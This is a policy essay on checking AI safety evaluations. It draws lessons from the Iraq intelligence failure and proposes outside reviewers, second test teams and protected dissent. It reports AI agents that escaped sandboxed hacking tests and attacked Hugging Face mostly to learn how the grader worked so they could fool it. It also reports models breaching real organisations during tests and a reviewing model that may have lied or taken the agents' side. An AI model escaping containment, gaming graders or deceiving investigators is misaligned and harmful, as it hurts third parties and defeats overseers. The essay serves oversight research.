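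The top score should have aroused suspicion. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks and its human reviewers 249, which leaves between 482 and 531 sound ones. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, and perhaps more than 100. Some checks passed incomplete solutions, and others failed correct ones for lacking details that weren't in the instructions.

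These errors can distort a safety rating in either direction. In a test of dangerous abilities, an overly strict check makes a model look safer than it is, and a lax one makes it look more dangerous. OpenAI uses such tests in its Preparedness Framework and acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Public access did not expose the faults quickly. They emerged once someone examined individual tasks alongside the models' attempts.

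On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, though the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

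### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, could hack. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but some got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

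OpenAI wrote in its technical report that there had been an earlier sign around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused the tests and closed some of the holes. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

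What happened at OpenAI resembles the way warnings about Curveball faded as they moved up the CIA, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody at OpenAI is known to have argued for stopping the tests and been overruled. OpenAI's staff knew parts of the problem but did not put them together. No outside secrecy rule stopped them from doing so, so publishing more might not have prevented the attack.

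OpenAI then brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, interviewed nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

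The investigators' main correction was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the marking system worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had said that they attacked to steal the test answers, but the messages showed that the agents could already generate those. The investigators published this six weeks after the attack ended, and could not have established it from a summary.

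Returning a second and third time also helped the investigators. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

The investigation had limits similar to some that Brian Jones or the CIA's contractors had faced. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR acknowledged that it wanted companies to stay willing to invite outsiders and that this had influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

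The investigators also could not read everything themselves. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, which raises the same objection as asking a suspect to summarise the evidence. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied.

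### Raw transcripts for cleared reviewers

The Hugging Face investigation is the best available example to follow when checking a classified test. Cleared reviewers could read the transcripts and choose which ones to see, since a developer or agency that picks them may unintentionally leave out the important ones. After the attack, METR called for even more access. According to The Decoder, it wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

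METR estimated that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, in addition to staff time at METR and OpenAI. A classified version would cost more, because the reviewers would need secure computers powerful enough to run an AI model to help with the reading. That model should preferably come from a different developer than the one under review.

Outside review also creates a security risk. The transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, so each extra copy is dangerous. Getting clearances takes time, and many of the people best able to read the transcripts work for the companies under test or hope to. An agency could reduce the security risk if reviewers read the transcripts only on its premises, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

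METR's report also opened with a short statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions. Cleared reviewers could publish a similar statement without revealing any secret. The public would learn only whether qualified people agreed with the rating, but that is more than readers of the October 2002 White Paper learned about the drones.

### A second team with its own tests

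A second team could repeat an evaluation before officials relied on it. The repeat would be worth doing only if the team wrote some of its own tasks and instructions. Two teams that use the same faulty tasks will reach the same wrong answer, and METR warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed a view before they looked at the automated analysis. The CIA should have asked its contractors to do the same. However, the engineers saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had already flagged, so they could not catch faults in the other 445.

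METR says that one of its evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. Two teams working at the same time could therefore finish within the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows, if the developer agreed to take part. The NSA and CAISI could each run an evaluation if the NSA shared enough about its threshold for CAISI to design a fair test. This would require about twice as many skilled testers, who are scarce, and would put more copies of an unreleased model outside the company that built it.

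The teams will sometimes disagree, and officials who have not decided in advance how to handle this may choose the result they prefer. Officials could instead require the rating to include both results and the reasons for the difference, much as METR published three readings.

### A dissent that the decision-maker must answer

The intelligence directives protect disagreement in written analysis, where it can appear in a footnote. A rating against a threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it, so it has no natural place for dissent. A tester who thinks the threshold or the test is wrong needs another way to record that objection.

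The simplest remedy is to attach any written dissent to the rating, unedited, and require the decision-maker to answer it before acting. Because the NSA helps design the hacking test and also applies the threshold, a dissent about the test should also go to someone outside the agency, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

Outside reviewers need the same protection in their contracts, because a reviewer who needs permission to complain from the organisation under review is independent only while the two agree. OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI had not used its review to change any conclusions, but warned against mistaking the arrangement for "robust formal oversight".

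Requiring leaders to answer warnings would take up their time, and most warnings would turn out to be minor. OpenAI's staff on call in June presumably dealt with many harmless alerts. Stopping a test after every objection would be disruptive, and people would soon look for ways around the rule. Requiring a named person to give reasons for continuing would be much less disruptive and would leave a record that investigators could check later.

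### Evidence that would decide between the positions

More experiments with planted faults could measure how much secrecy hinders reviewers. Researchers could hide a harmless fault in a model, ask many teams to find it, and randomly give each team a summary, the transcripts, or the model itself. If teams with only a summary did nearly as well as the rest, Kokotajlo's argument would be much weaker. The case for secret testing with a few cleared reviewers would be stronger if small teams with full access did as well as large open groups.

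A register of testing errors would help show whether errors tend to make models look safer or more dangerous. Each entry would record when the error began, who found it, what access they had, and which way it had skewed the result. Testers doing classified work could contribute the dates and the direction of the error without describing the test. After a few years, readers could see whether secret errors lasted longer than public ones, though the register would still omit errors that nobody found.

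The United States discovered its mistake about Iraq only because it invaded and searched the country. Learning whether a particular AI safety rating was right would be harder. If officials rate a model as safe and someone later uses it to help carry out a serious attack, the error will probably become obvious. But if they rate it as dangerous and restrict it, and no attack follows, nobody will know whether the restriction prevented one.

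Judgments about AI models would be easier to check afterwards than those about Iraq's weapons. Testers who don't know the original result could use better methods to re-examine a model that officials rated two years earlier. This would require developers to keep their old models and agencies to keep the original tasks and transcripts.
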